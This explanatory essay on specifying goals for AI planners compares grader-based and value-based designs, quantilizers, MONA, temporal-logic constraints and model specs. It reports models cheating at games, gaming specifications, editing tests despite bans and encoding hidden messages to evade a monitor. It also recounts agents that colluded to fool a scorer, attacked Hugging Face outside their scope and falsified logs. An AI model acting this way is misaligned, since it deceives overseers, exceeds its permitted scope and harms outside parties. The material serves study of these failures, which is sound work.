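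Shah also rejected the idea that considering only two or three plans makes a planner safer, because those plans aren't random and it matters how the planner generated them. The courier example supports both sides. The robot usually stayed off the pedestrian square when it chose from a small sample of ordinary plans, but not when it chose from a large one. However, the small sample was safe only because it came from drivers who mostly avoid the square. Five plans from a generator that favours shortcuts wouldn't give the same protection.

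Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. A person can love their mother without an exactly correct definition of love, and small changes to that love rarely lead to disaster. He claimed that a grader has to be far more accurate, because a maximizer will find the grader's worst mistake among an enormous number of plans. Shah answered that a grader needs to be accurate only about the plans its actor can find, and that wrong values can also direct a powerful search. Another commenter pointed out that a grader can tolerate imperfections too. For instance, if it compares each plan with a billion examples and averages the results, removing a few examples will hardly change the grade.

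Turner and Shah also disagreed about which agents count as optimizing a grader. Turner wrote pseudocode for an agent that values diamonds. The agent repeatedly changes its plan if the change is predicted to lead to more diamonds. Shah thought this looked just like an agent that optimizes a grader. Turner acknowledged that he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction, and none of the definitions he tried satisfied him.

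| Task | Turner | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Build an agent that maximizes a grader's scores | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Choose a grader that leads such an agent to good results | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Build an agent that acts on chosen values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Choose values that lead such an agent to good results | Hard | Hard |

Turner is right to warn that if a grader makes large mistakes about some plans, a planner that maximizes the grader's score over a wide enough range will find those plans, as in the example with misleading plans. His distinction between wanting a result and wanting a high score is also useful if the planner can learn that its grader is wrong. The courier's learned rule gave a 16-minute delivery a score of 2, although the customer would already have left. A planner that only wants a high score has no reason to correct the rule, but one that treats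 the score as evidence about what the dispatcher wants can change its plan when it learns that the customer has left.

Turner has not shown that designers can avoid the problem by giving an AI values instead of a grader. Shah's objection applies to any such design, because the process that gives the AI its values may give it the wrong ones. A robot given the goal "fastest route to G" drives through the garden, even though no one asked it to fool a grader.

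### Are powerful plans dangerous in themselves?

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalized dialogue between its author and Wentworth, presents an argument that having the planner only suggest plans, so that an instructor can try to catch such mistakes, does not remove the danger. The same proposal appears in the dispute over tool AI.

In the dialogue, Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ordered by how likely they are to work. Money, equipment and influence help with nearly any difficult task, so most of the plans near the top involve acquiring them. Human values are complicated, and most ways of acquiring resources conflict with them. The conflict is in the plans themselves, so it exists whether an AI carries out a plan or only prints it for a person. On this view, the difficult part is finding a plan that cures cancer and is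 also acceptable.

The paper gives two reasons why reading each plan and rejecting the bad ones might fail. People may not recognize a harmful plan, and they may have to read an enormous number before they find a good one. For example, suppose a plan consists of many yes-or-no choices, and 40 of them must go a particular way for the plan to respect what people value. Only one plan in 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, would do so by chance. At one plan per second, reading that many would take about 35,000 years.

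But this count assumes that a planner is equally likely to return any plan that works, which isn't true of a planner that draws on how people usually do things. Few people who work on cancer have tried to seize power first, so a model of their plans would rarely produce a plan that does. The dialogue raises the possibility that training an AI to produce reasonable-looking plans would make harmful ones harder to spot. That is a real concern, but it is separate from how many bad plans are on the list.

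Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the dialogue mentions as unconvinced, objected that the argument would prove too much. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure but clearly fails for chess. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, and asked why it should hold for curing cancer but not for chess.

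Several commenters answered that whether search is safe depends on how difficult the task is and how closely it involves the real world. A chess program is safe because its designers can describe every action it may consider, and all of them are chess moves. One commenter imagined a more general planner that also models the players. It plans to win by asking its opponent, a grandmaster, a friendly question about his trip to Madrid, so that he realizes it knows about his affair and tries to lose.

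Ngo agreed that such broad abilities might help a planner do better at the task, but he didn't think it would need them to do very well. Selecting AI systems for success at a task may therefore produce a system that is much better at science than at gaining power. He thought this might be true of the first systems able to do groundbreaking research, although he expected later systems to be capable enough to take over anyway.

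The actions available to a planner matter at least as much as the difficulty of its task. Driving along the courier's four roads cannot threaten a government, however long the planner searches. The argument in the dialogue gets stronger as the planner can take more actions, and is strongest for an agent that can write and run any program.

### Games and tests with a second way to win

*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes experiments in which language models had the goal of winning at tic-tac-toe against a program that plays perfectly. No sequence of legal moves could beat the program, but the models could also change the files that ran the game.

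Most often, the models that cheated edited the file that stored the current position. Some gave themselves an extra turn, removed the opponent's pieces or set up a position one move from winning. Less often, they changed the rules for deciding who had won. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3-mini, tried to replace the opponent with a weaker one. When told not to lose, models frequently quit the game, which fully met the stated goal but didn't provide the game a user would have wanted.

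*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports that Bondarenko and colleagues demonstrated similar behaviour in 2025 with reasoning models and a simple chess task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the chess study among its evidence that such behaviour is well documented in frontier models.

Chess and tic-tac-toe are two narrow settings, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight more. They counted an action as specification gaming if it scored high and the model's developers or users did not intend it.

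| Setting | What the model could do to score well |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withhold the rating link from angry customers |
| Data entry | Invent a summary of an article that is missing |
| Email assistant | Hide an email that recommends a better assistant |
| Sales | Record invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Programming, easy and hard problems | Write code that passes a test with a wrong answer in it |
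| Multiple choice, revealed score | Pick a wrong answer that the grader is said to reward |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Pick a harmful action that earns a high reward |

In the data entry setting, one model opened an empty file, read the scoring program and saw that it checked only the format of the answer. The model then made up a summary of the missing article. In the customer service and email settings, a single choice could have an innocent explanation, so the rate of gaming was the difference between two conditions. For example, if a model withheld the link from 40% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, its rate would be 30%.

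Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The second model gamed the specification more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the first models made too little progress in the harder settings to be able to cheat.

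More reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models with adjustable reasoning gamed the specification more often at the high setting than at the low one, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The two Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot. This would be surprising if cheating always came from a deliberate search for high scores, so some of it may be a habit from training.

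The researchers designed every setting to include an opportunity to cheat, so the results don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work. In several settings, an honest attempt also could not get full marks, because the valid sales did not add up to the quota, one article did not exist, and correct code failed the faulty test. Similarly, an honest player could not beat the perfect tic-tac-toe opponent.

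The less often honest attempts succeed, the larger the share of successes that come from cheating. Suppose one attempt in a thousand cheats and always passes the test. If half of the honest attempts also pass, cheating accounts for only 0.2% of the successes. If one honest attempt in a thousand passes, cheating accounts for half of them, and if the task is impossible, it accounts for all of them. A planner that searches until a plan passes the goal test can therefore only return a cheating plan for an impossible task. For example, if road A–G closes, the courier can reach G only through the garden.

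### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their ability to exploit software security flaws. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

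OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and together posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 then took part in the attack. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that the test's developers had unintentionally made impossible, because the flaw the agents had to exploit could not be exploited.

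Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof of success that each task required. But they believed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained the proof in the wrong way, so instead of submitting it, they organized large joint projects to fool the scorer or tamper with it. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

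As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added that second check, so the agents could have cheated without any of this. They were trying to satisfy a scorer they had only predicted. The boy in Turner's example also works from a model of his mother's ratings, but his model is accurate. The agents also investigated how to alter or delete the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some small-scale falsification.

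Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to get information for the others. This suggests that not every agent cared only about its own score, though those that took part may have expected to benefit from the results. The messages show that the agents tried hard to beat the scorer, but not whether they had a lasting desire for high scores or had picked up the aim from the test and from each other.

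The investigators had about 1,300 very long records to examine, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, apart from cases it noted.

The incident is evidence against the idea that a task is safe because its subject is isolated from the real world. Each agent was assigned to exploit one piece of software inside a closed test. But the goal test rewarded a result, the agents could run their own programs, and some had no permitted plan that could succeed. The test's designers had not made Hugging Face part of the task, but the agents used it anyway.

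## Combining goals with limits on how they are reached

The dispatcher who forgot about the garden could look for a more complete goal, or she could keep the goal "be at G" and limit how the robot may reach it. Designers have proposed four kinds of limit.

| Design | What the instructor adds to the goal | What search still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on histories | Conditions that the whole trip must meet | Everything the conditions leave open |
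| Ratings of actions | A judgement of each action before its results are in | Which highly rated actions to take |
| Weaker selection | A set of ordinary plans, or a target level | Which fairly good plan to use |
| Rules with judgement | A few fixed rules, plus reasons or defaults | What to do where no fixed rule applies |

### Constraints on the whole trip

If the dispatcher adds "never use road B–G" to the goal, the planner returns S–A–G at 7 minutes. The ban has to apply to the whole route, because the robot ends at G either way.

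Planning researchers write such constraints in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) presents a language of this kind, in which occ(a) means that action a occurs. These formulas apply it to the courier:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| final(at(G)) | The robot is at G at the end |
| always(¬occ(drive(B, G))) | The robot never drives from B to G |
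| eventually(occ(soundHorn)) | The robot sounds its horn at some point |
| until(covered(parcel), at(G)) | The parcel stays covered until the robot is at G |

A planner can check these formulas while it builds a plan. After each action, it works out what the rest of the plan must still satisfy, which Bienvenu and colleagues call progression. After the drive from S to B, the ban on driving from B to G still applies. If the next action is that drive, the planner drops the plan and every longer plan that begins the same way. It does not drop an unfinished plan for lacking a horn signal, because the signal may still come later. The outstanding formulas also serve as a memory, so this planner can handle a round trip from S to G, which the courier's reaction table could not.

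Bienvenu and colleagues use the formulas mainly for preferences. Their example is Claire, who wants to be at home and no longer hungry. She scores her options by how far they are from ideal, with 0 for takeaway food, 0.2 for cooking without leaving home, 0.7 for a restaurant and 0.9 for cooking if she has to go out first. If road A–G closes, a planner that bans driving through the garden finds no plan, while one that only prefers to avoid the garden plans a route through it. The dispatcher has to choose between a ban and a preference before she knows how urgent the parcel will be.

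The advantage of a constraint over the incomplete goal is that it holds however much time the garden route would save. But a list of prohibitions can be incomplete too. Because the roads are two-way, the formula in the table still allows the robot to cross the garden on its way back from G to B. In the town where 5 of 100 routes go through gardens, a dispatcher who knows about only four of them can ban those four. The planner will still take the fifth whenever it is the fastest, and garden routes tend to be fast.

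An omission from HTN methods can leave the planner without a plan, while an omission from a list of prohibitions can let through a plan that the dispatcher would hate. She could write a more general constraint, such as "never damage a plant", which covers all five gardens, but then somebody has to define "damage" and the world model has to predict it.

### Rating actions before their results

Instead of listing forbidden actions, the dispatcher could rate each action the robot considers. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) credit Paul Christiano with an early version of this idea, the "approval-directed agent" of 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would make the moves she considers good, even if a better move existed that she couldn't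 appreciate.

The overseer's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake, not just which action is best. Suppose the robot thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and the dispatcher overseeing it knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the robot crosses. If she rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the robot takes the detour. Her ratings are like a utility function in this respect, but she needs to rate only the actions that come up.

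If the dispatcher rates actions carelessly, the robot will make poor choices, but it has no distant result to pursue against her wishes. Turner's warning about graders still applies if the robot searches widely for highly rated actions.

Ought (2022), a research organisation, made a related argument for supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed or fail. Ought wanted trust in AI systems to rest on the same kind of understanding. To find out whether iron supplements help, for instance, a system could clarify the question, search for papers, discard those with weak methods and summarise the rest. People would train a model for each step with examples and feedback about that step alone.

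This resembles an HTN method with a trained model filling in each subtask. Ought argues for it because it can work for tasks such as forecasting over decades, where nobody can wait for the outcome, and because it gives the system no measure of the final result to game. But Ought concedes that designers can almost always improve a system's score on any one measure by training all its parts together on the final result, as happened in image recognition and language processing. The parts may then stop doing the subtasks they are named for.

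### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea of approval into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose, in state s, the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + V(s′),

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the expected sum of all later rewards. MONA replaces the second term and maximizes

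r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

For example, suppose the courier scores 10 points minus one per minute, and loses another 5 if a camera sees it in the garden. The courier can spend a minute covering the camera before it sets off.

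| Plan | Minutes | Seen in the garden? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–A–G | 7 | No | 3 |
| S–B–G | 5 | Yes | 0 |
| Cover the camera, then S–B–G | 6 | No | 4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first action, covering the camera, with the 4 points that follow. With MONA, the dispatcher rates that action on its own, and training gives it no credit for later rewards. This works even if she doesn't recognise the trick, as long as she sees no reason to approve of covering a camera.

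Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming task and then code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered very little. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its code scored highly during training but did badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, it scored lower during training but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training could improve it.

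In the second environment, a model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It summarized the application of a Welsh teacher, which it was supposed to accept, in neutral language. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the model described the same income and expenses more doubtfully and then rejected the application. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

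In one run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it hid the information anyway. They suspect that it tended not to mention nationality even before training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce hidden messages, but it does not show that pressure from the monitor caused them.

The third environment was a small grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and a camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead put one block in front of the camera, then pushed both blocks into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers made the approval ratings less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task. But even with very inaccurate ratings, some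 intermediate planning distance gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

In the programming and loan environments, both methods used the same ratings for each step, yet only ordinary reinforcement learning produced the hacks. So rating steps is not enough if training still rewards an early step for what a later one achieves. The ratings also must not depend on results. When the researchers rated each loan summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, nationality reappeared in the summaries.

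MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises each test case and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough to evaluate, or improve the evaluation by other means.

The method also has a drawback, because an overseer may reject good steps that she doesn't understand. Suppose the robot discovers that waiting two minutes at S lets it avoid a long queue at A. To the dispatcher, this may look as pointless as covering the camera, and MONA would discourage both. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players but proved brilliant. They think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They developed the method for future systems whose strategies people can't judge reliably, and don't recommend it for today's systems, for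 which they consider better monitoring sufficient.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

A planner can also reduce the risk of an unusual harmful plan by selecting less strongly. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantilizer. It starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as the plans people would make, and ranks them by expected utility. It then chooses at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

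In the earlier records, 1% of ordinary trips crossed the pedestrian square. Suppose one crossing in ten hurts somebody and the other routes are harmless. An ordinary trip then has a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 chance of hurting somebody.

| q | Through A | Through B | Across the square | Average minutes | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary driving) | 70% | 29% | 1% | 6.4 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 2% | 5.8 | 0.002 |
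| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 4.8 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.0 | 0.1 |

With q = 0.1, the fastest tenth of ordinary trips consists of the 1% across the square and another 9% through B. Choosing from this tenth makes each of those trips ten times as likely. In general, a quantilizer can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is among ordinary plans, so the expected harm can't be more than 1/q times that of ordinary plans. The courier reaches this limit because the harmful route is also the fastest. If the slow route through A were harmful instead, the 0.1-quantilizer would never use it.

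The guarantee doesn't require anyone to know which plans are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee achieves higher expected utility than quantilizing. If a method made some plan more than 1/q times as likely as usual, and all the harm came from that plan, the method would break the limit. Any method with the guarantee must therefore keep every plan at or below that ratio. Within that constraint, expected utility is highest when the best-ranked plan gets its full allowance, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how a quantilizer works. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this optimality result the important part of Taylor's work, since other techniques can also keep a system close to ordinary behaviour.

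One such technique, drawing N plans and taking the best, gives a similar limit, because no plan can become more than N times as likely as before. With five draws, the courier crosses the square on about 5% of trips, so the chance of harm is about 0.005.

Quantilizers depend heavily on the ordinary plans they start with. *When to use quantilization* justifies relying on people's plans by noting that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but is unlikely to forget mistakes they often make themselves. If ordinary plans already do a lot of harm, a limit of ten times that harm is very high. The limit is also weak for hard tasks. If only one ordinary plan in a million works, a quantilizer that reliably succeeds needs a q of about one in a million, and its guarantee allows up to a million times the usual harm.

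MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when they make repeated choices. Suppose a harmful scheme needs three unusual steps, each of which people take 1% of the time, so they complete all three once in a million attempts. A robot that applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each step separately might take each one 10% of the time. It would then complete the scheme once in a thousand attempts, a thousand times as often as people do.

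Another way to select less strongly is to accept any plan that scores above some threshold. But this rule still allows the highest-scoring plan, and it might also allow a plan to build a maximizer and let it take over. A quantilizer would rarely build a maximizer if people rarely do.

### Aiming for a set level

Aspiration-based designs aim for a set level of some quantity instead of a minimum. If the dispatcher asks for at least 6 parcels a day, a system that delivers as many as possible still meets the goal. The dispatcher could rule this out by asking for an average of exactly 6.

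To reach the target over several steps, the planner first works out the lowest and highest average totals it can still reach after each action. Suppose that working near B would let the robot average anywhere from 3 to 9 parcels. The target of 6 is halfway through this range. The robot then learns whether road B–G is open, and the two answers are equally likely. If the road is open, the range becomes 5 to 13, and if it is closed, 1 to 5. The planner again aims for the halfway point, which is 9 if the road is open and 3 if it is closed, so the overall average is 6. If the only available actions lead to averages of 4 and 9, the planner can still average 6 by choosing the second with probability 0.4, because 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.

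This works if the world model is accurate and the target is within reach. But a plan that delivers 12 parcels or none on a coin toss also averages 6, and so does a plan that carefully delivers 6 but crosses the garden. Many plans usually hit the target, while only a few maximize a quantity. Researchers hope to use this freedom to choose plans that meet general safety criteria, such as changing the environment as little as possible. Somebody still has to write those criteria and may leave something out.

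### Fixed rules and discretion

Developers of language models can't list every request their models will receive, so they write documents that combine fixed rules with discretion. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says a model can be guided by clear rules and decision procedures, or by good judgement that it applies to each case. The company relies mostly on judgement, and most of the document describes factors and priorities for the model to weigh, with the reasons behind them. Anthropic compares this to trusting senior professionals instead of giving them rigid checklists.

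The document also contains a short list of "hard constraints", such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that such rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic therefore keeps them for a few behaviours with especially high stakes. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, for example to rank the model's responses.

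OpenAI's Model Spec also combines a few fixed rules with a larger flexible part, but organises the flexible part differently. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command", in which every policy and instruction has a level of authority. If instructions conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with more authority. For example, no user can override the safety boundary against helping with a bomb. The policy against abuse is only a default, so a user who asks for a humorous insult should generally get one. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that most of the document consists of guidelines that users and developers can override.

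The two companies therefore agree that a few rules should hold whatever anyone asks. For everything else, the Model Spec emphasises who may change a default, while the constitution emphasises how the model should weigh the considerations. Both approaches still require judgement. A dispatcher who asks for the fastest trip without mentioning gardens has not overridden a default about them. OpenAI writes that a model acting on its own should fill in such missing details while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world. The dispatcher wanted this from her robot, but it depends on the model inferring that flowers matter.

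### Whether prohibitions restrain models

A planner that uses temporal logic enforces a ban by removing plans that violate it from the search, but a ban in a language model's prompt is just more text for the model to take into account. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether such a ban works. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested this with programming tasks that no honest solution could pass.

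The researchers took tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right results. For example, a changed test might require a function that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. In some tasks they changed one expected answer, and in others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions gave the written task description priority over the tests, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. The models could read and edit the tests, but every prompt contained the sentence "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS".

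GPT-5 was given a strict prompt to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to shape its code to pass the tests. On 349 tasks about repairing real software, it passed 76% of those with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated much less on 103 short programming problems, passing 2.9% of those with one changed answer.

Wording made a large difference on the short problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strict one. The strict prompt reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the software repairs, GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The loosest prompt included the instruction to "pass all tests", which partly encouraged cheating. But removing those words made little difference until the prompt also described what to do about a faulty test.

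The ban on editing tests covered only one way to cheat, and the models found others:

- One model made a value count as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory comparisons both succeeded.
- Another counted how often a test had called a function and returned a different answer the second time.
- Others recognised a particular test and supplied the answer it expected.

Incomplete rules explain only some of the cheating. The strict prompt also prohibited these workarounds, at least in general terms. Every prompt explicitly forbade editing the tests, yet such edits accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on software repairs with contradictory tests. Agents in the Hugging Face incident likewise joined an attack they recognised as outside the scope of their tasks.

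Zhong and colleagues also tried limits that did not depend on the model's cooperation. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero but made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only hurt ordinary performance less and stopped the models from editing the tests, but not from using the other methods of cheating. Automated monitors were less reliable, catching 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems and only 42% to 65% on software repairs. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified a wrong solution as necessary for "backward compatibility" with older software, and the monitor accepted this. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

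Another change gave the models an acceptable alternative when they could not succeed. A model that found an error in the task could end the task by submitting a request for human help. On the software repairs with contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. This option resembles the condition for giving up in the notation of Winikoff and colleagues. A dispatcher could likewise tell the courier to report back if the only open road to G runs through the garden.

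## Experiments that give language-model agents goals or instructions

ImpossibleBench tested whether language models obey a ban. Other experiments test whether a model does better when its instructions include a method as well as a goal. A method can change the result in three ways:

- **Missing knowledge.** "Go through B" helps a courier that has no travel times for the four roads.
- **Restricted search.** If the courier already has the travel times, "go through B" only saves it from comparing routes. It also rules out the detour through A when road B–G closes.
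- **Unreliable execution.** The courier may receive the steps "S to B, then B to G" and drive to A by mistake.

If a method does not raise a model's score, the method may contain nothing new, it may rule out good plans, or the model may be carrying out a good method badly. The score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Supplying the algorithm

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles of increasing size. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The models had to list every move without using tools, and a program checked each list. Each model made 25 attempts at each size.

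On the Tower of Hanoi, the models' scores began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues then added the standard recursive algorithm to the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. The scores did not improve, and they collapsed at about the same number of discs. The researchers had expected carrying out an algorithm to be much easier than devising one, so they concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps.

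Another explanation is that the models had already learned this famous algorithm, so the prompt added no new information. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping. A row contains n red checkers, an empty space and n blue checkers, and the two colours have to change places. A checker can only move forward, by sliding into the empty space or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. Adding an algorithm to the prompt again made no meaningful difference.

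But the algorithm supplied for Checker Jumping was a backtracking search, which tries every possible move for every checker, continues from each one and goes back if it gets stuck. It specifies how to search for a solution but not which move to make, so the models had as much searching to do as before. The Tower of Hanoi is therefore the better test of whether models can carry out a method.

### Objections and replies

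In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected to the design of these experiments. (He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One objection is that some solutions were too long for the models to write. Lawsen estimates that each move takes 10 tokens (words or parts of words), so a solution for 13 discs would take about 82,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. Some models also wrote that they would stop listing moves to keep the answer short.

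Lawsen accepts that the scores collapsed well before the models reached this limit, and argues that the models chose to stop early. However, stopping early alone would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made mistakes long before the end, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight discs. They also tested DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, so that it always wrote the most likely next token. Its scores still collapsed, at eight discs instead of nine, so random sampling did not cause the collapse.

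Lawsen also noticed that another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution at the larger sizes. A model that correctly recognised this would still have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes and pointed out that most models already failed at a size that needs only 11 crossings.

Lawsen then asked four models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, although he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. If the result holds up, the models knew the algorithm and made their mistakes while carrying it out step by step. Shojaee and colleagues object that running a program would not test whether a model can follow a long chain of steps itself. That is a fair reason to forbid programs in their experiment, but a person who only wants the puzzle solved can ask for one.

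### How small errors add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three models an even simpler rule for the Tower of Hanoi. To find which disc to move at move n, the model writes n in binary and finds the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. They also labelled the discs randomly so that memorised moves would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

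They explain this by the way a language model uses the text in front of it. At each step it should attend to only a few symbols, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors accumulate over a long text, and when the total passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong symbol. From this and some further assumptions, they derive a formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c:

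a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions, r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of wrong symbols that compete with the right one. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, it gives these values:

| Length of the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 400 | 6% |

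The noise per token is the same in every row, even though the pattern looks like a sudden loss of ability. Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with the answers to about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, and it usually fitted well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula did fit when the prompt required one particular method. A good fit doesn't prove that errors arise inside the model in this way, especially since r and q can differ for each model and task.

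The same researchers found a method that did help. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply numbers by first writing them as polynomials, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. This made Flash more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt. Flash could already multiply, so the prompt probably did not supply missing knowledge. The powers of x label each digit with its place, which may help the model attend to the right digits.

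### One step at a time

In the experiments described so far, one model had to write the whole solution. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) instead divided the Tower of Hanoi into single moves in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. For each move, they gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt.

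Several copies of the model answered each prompt, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong. If each copy is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

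To solve the whole puzzle, the vote has to be right at every step. For 20 discs (just over a million moves) and p = 0.999, the formula gives:

| Required lead | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The system solved the 20-disc puzzle without error. Every prompt contained the strategy, so the experiment can't show how much the strategy helped. Meyerson and colleagues report that models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, so earlier models probably didn't fail because they lacked that knowledge. Dividing the task into steps and voting made a known procedure reliable, but people had to define the steps.

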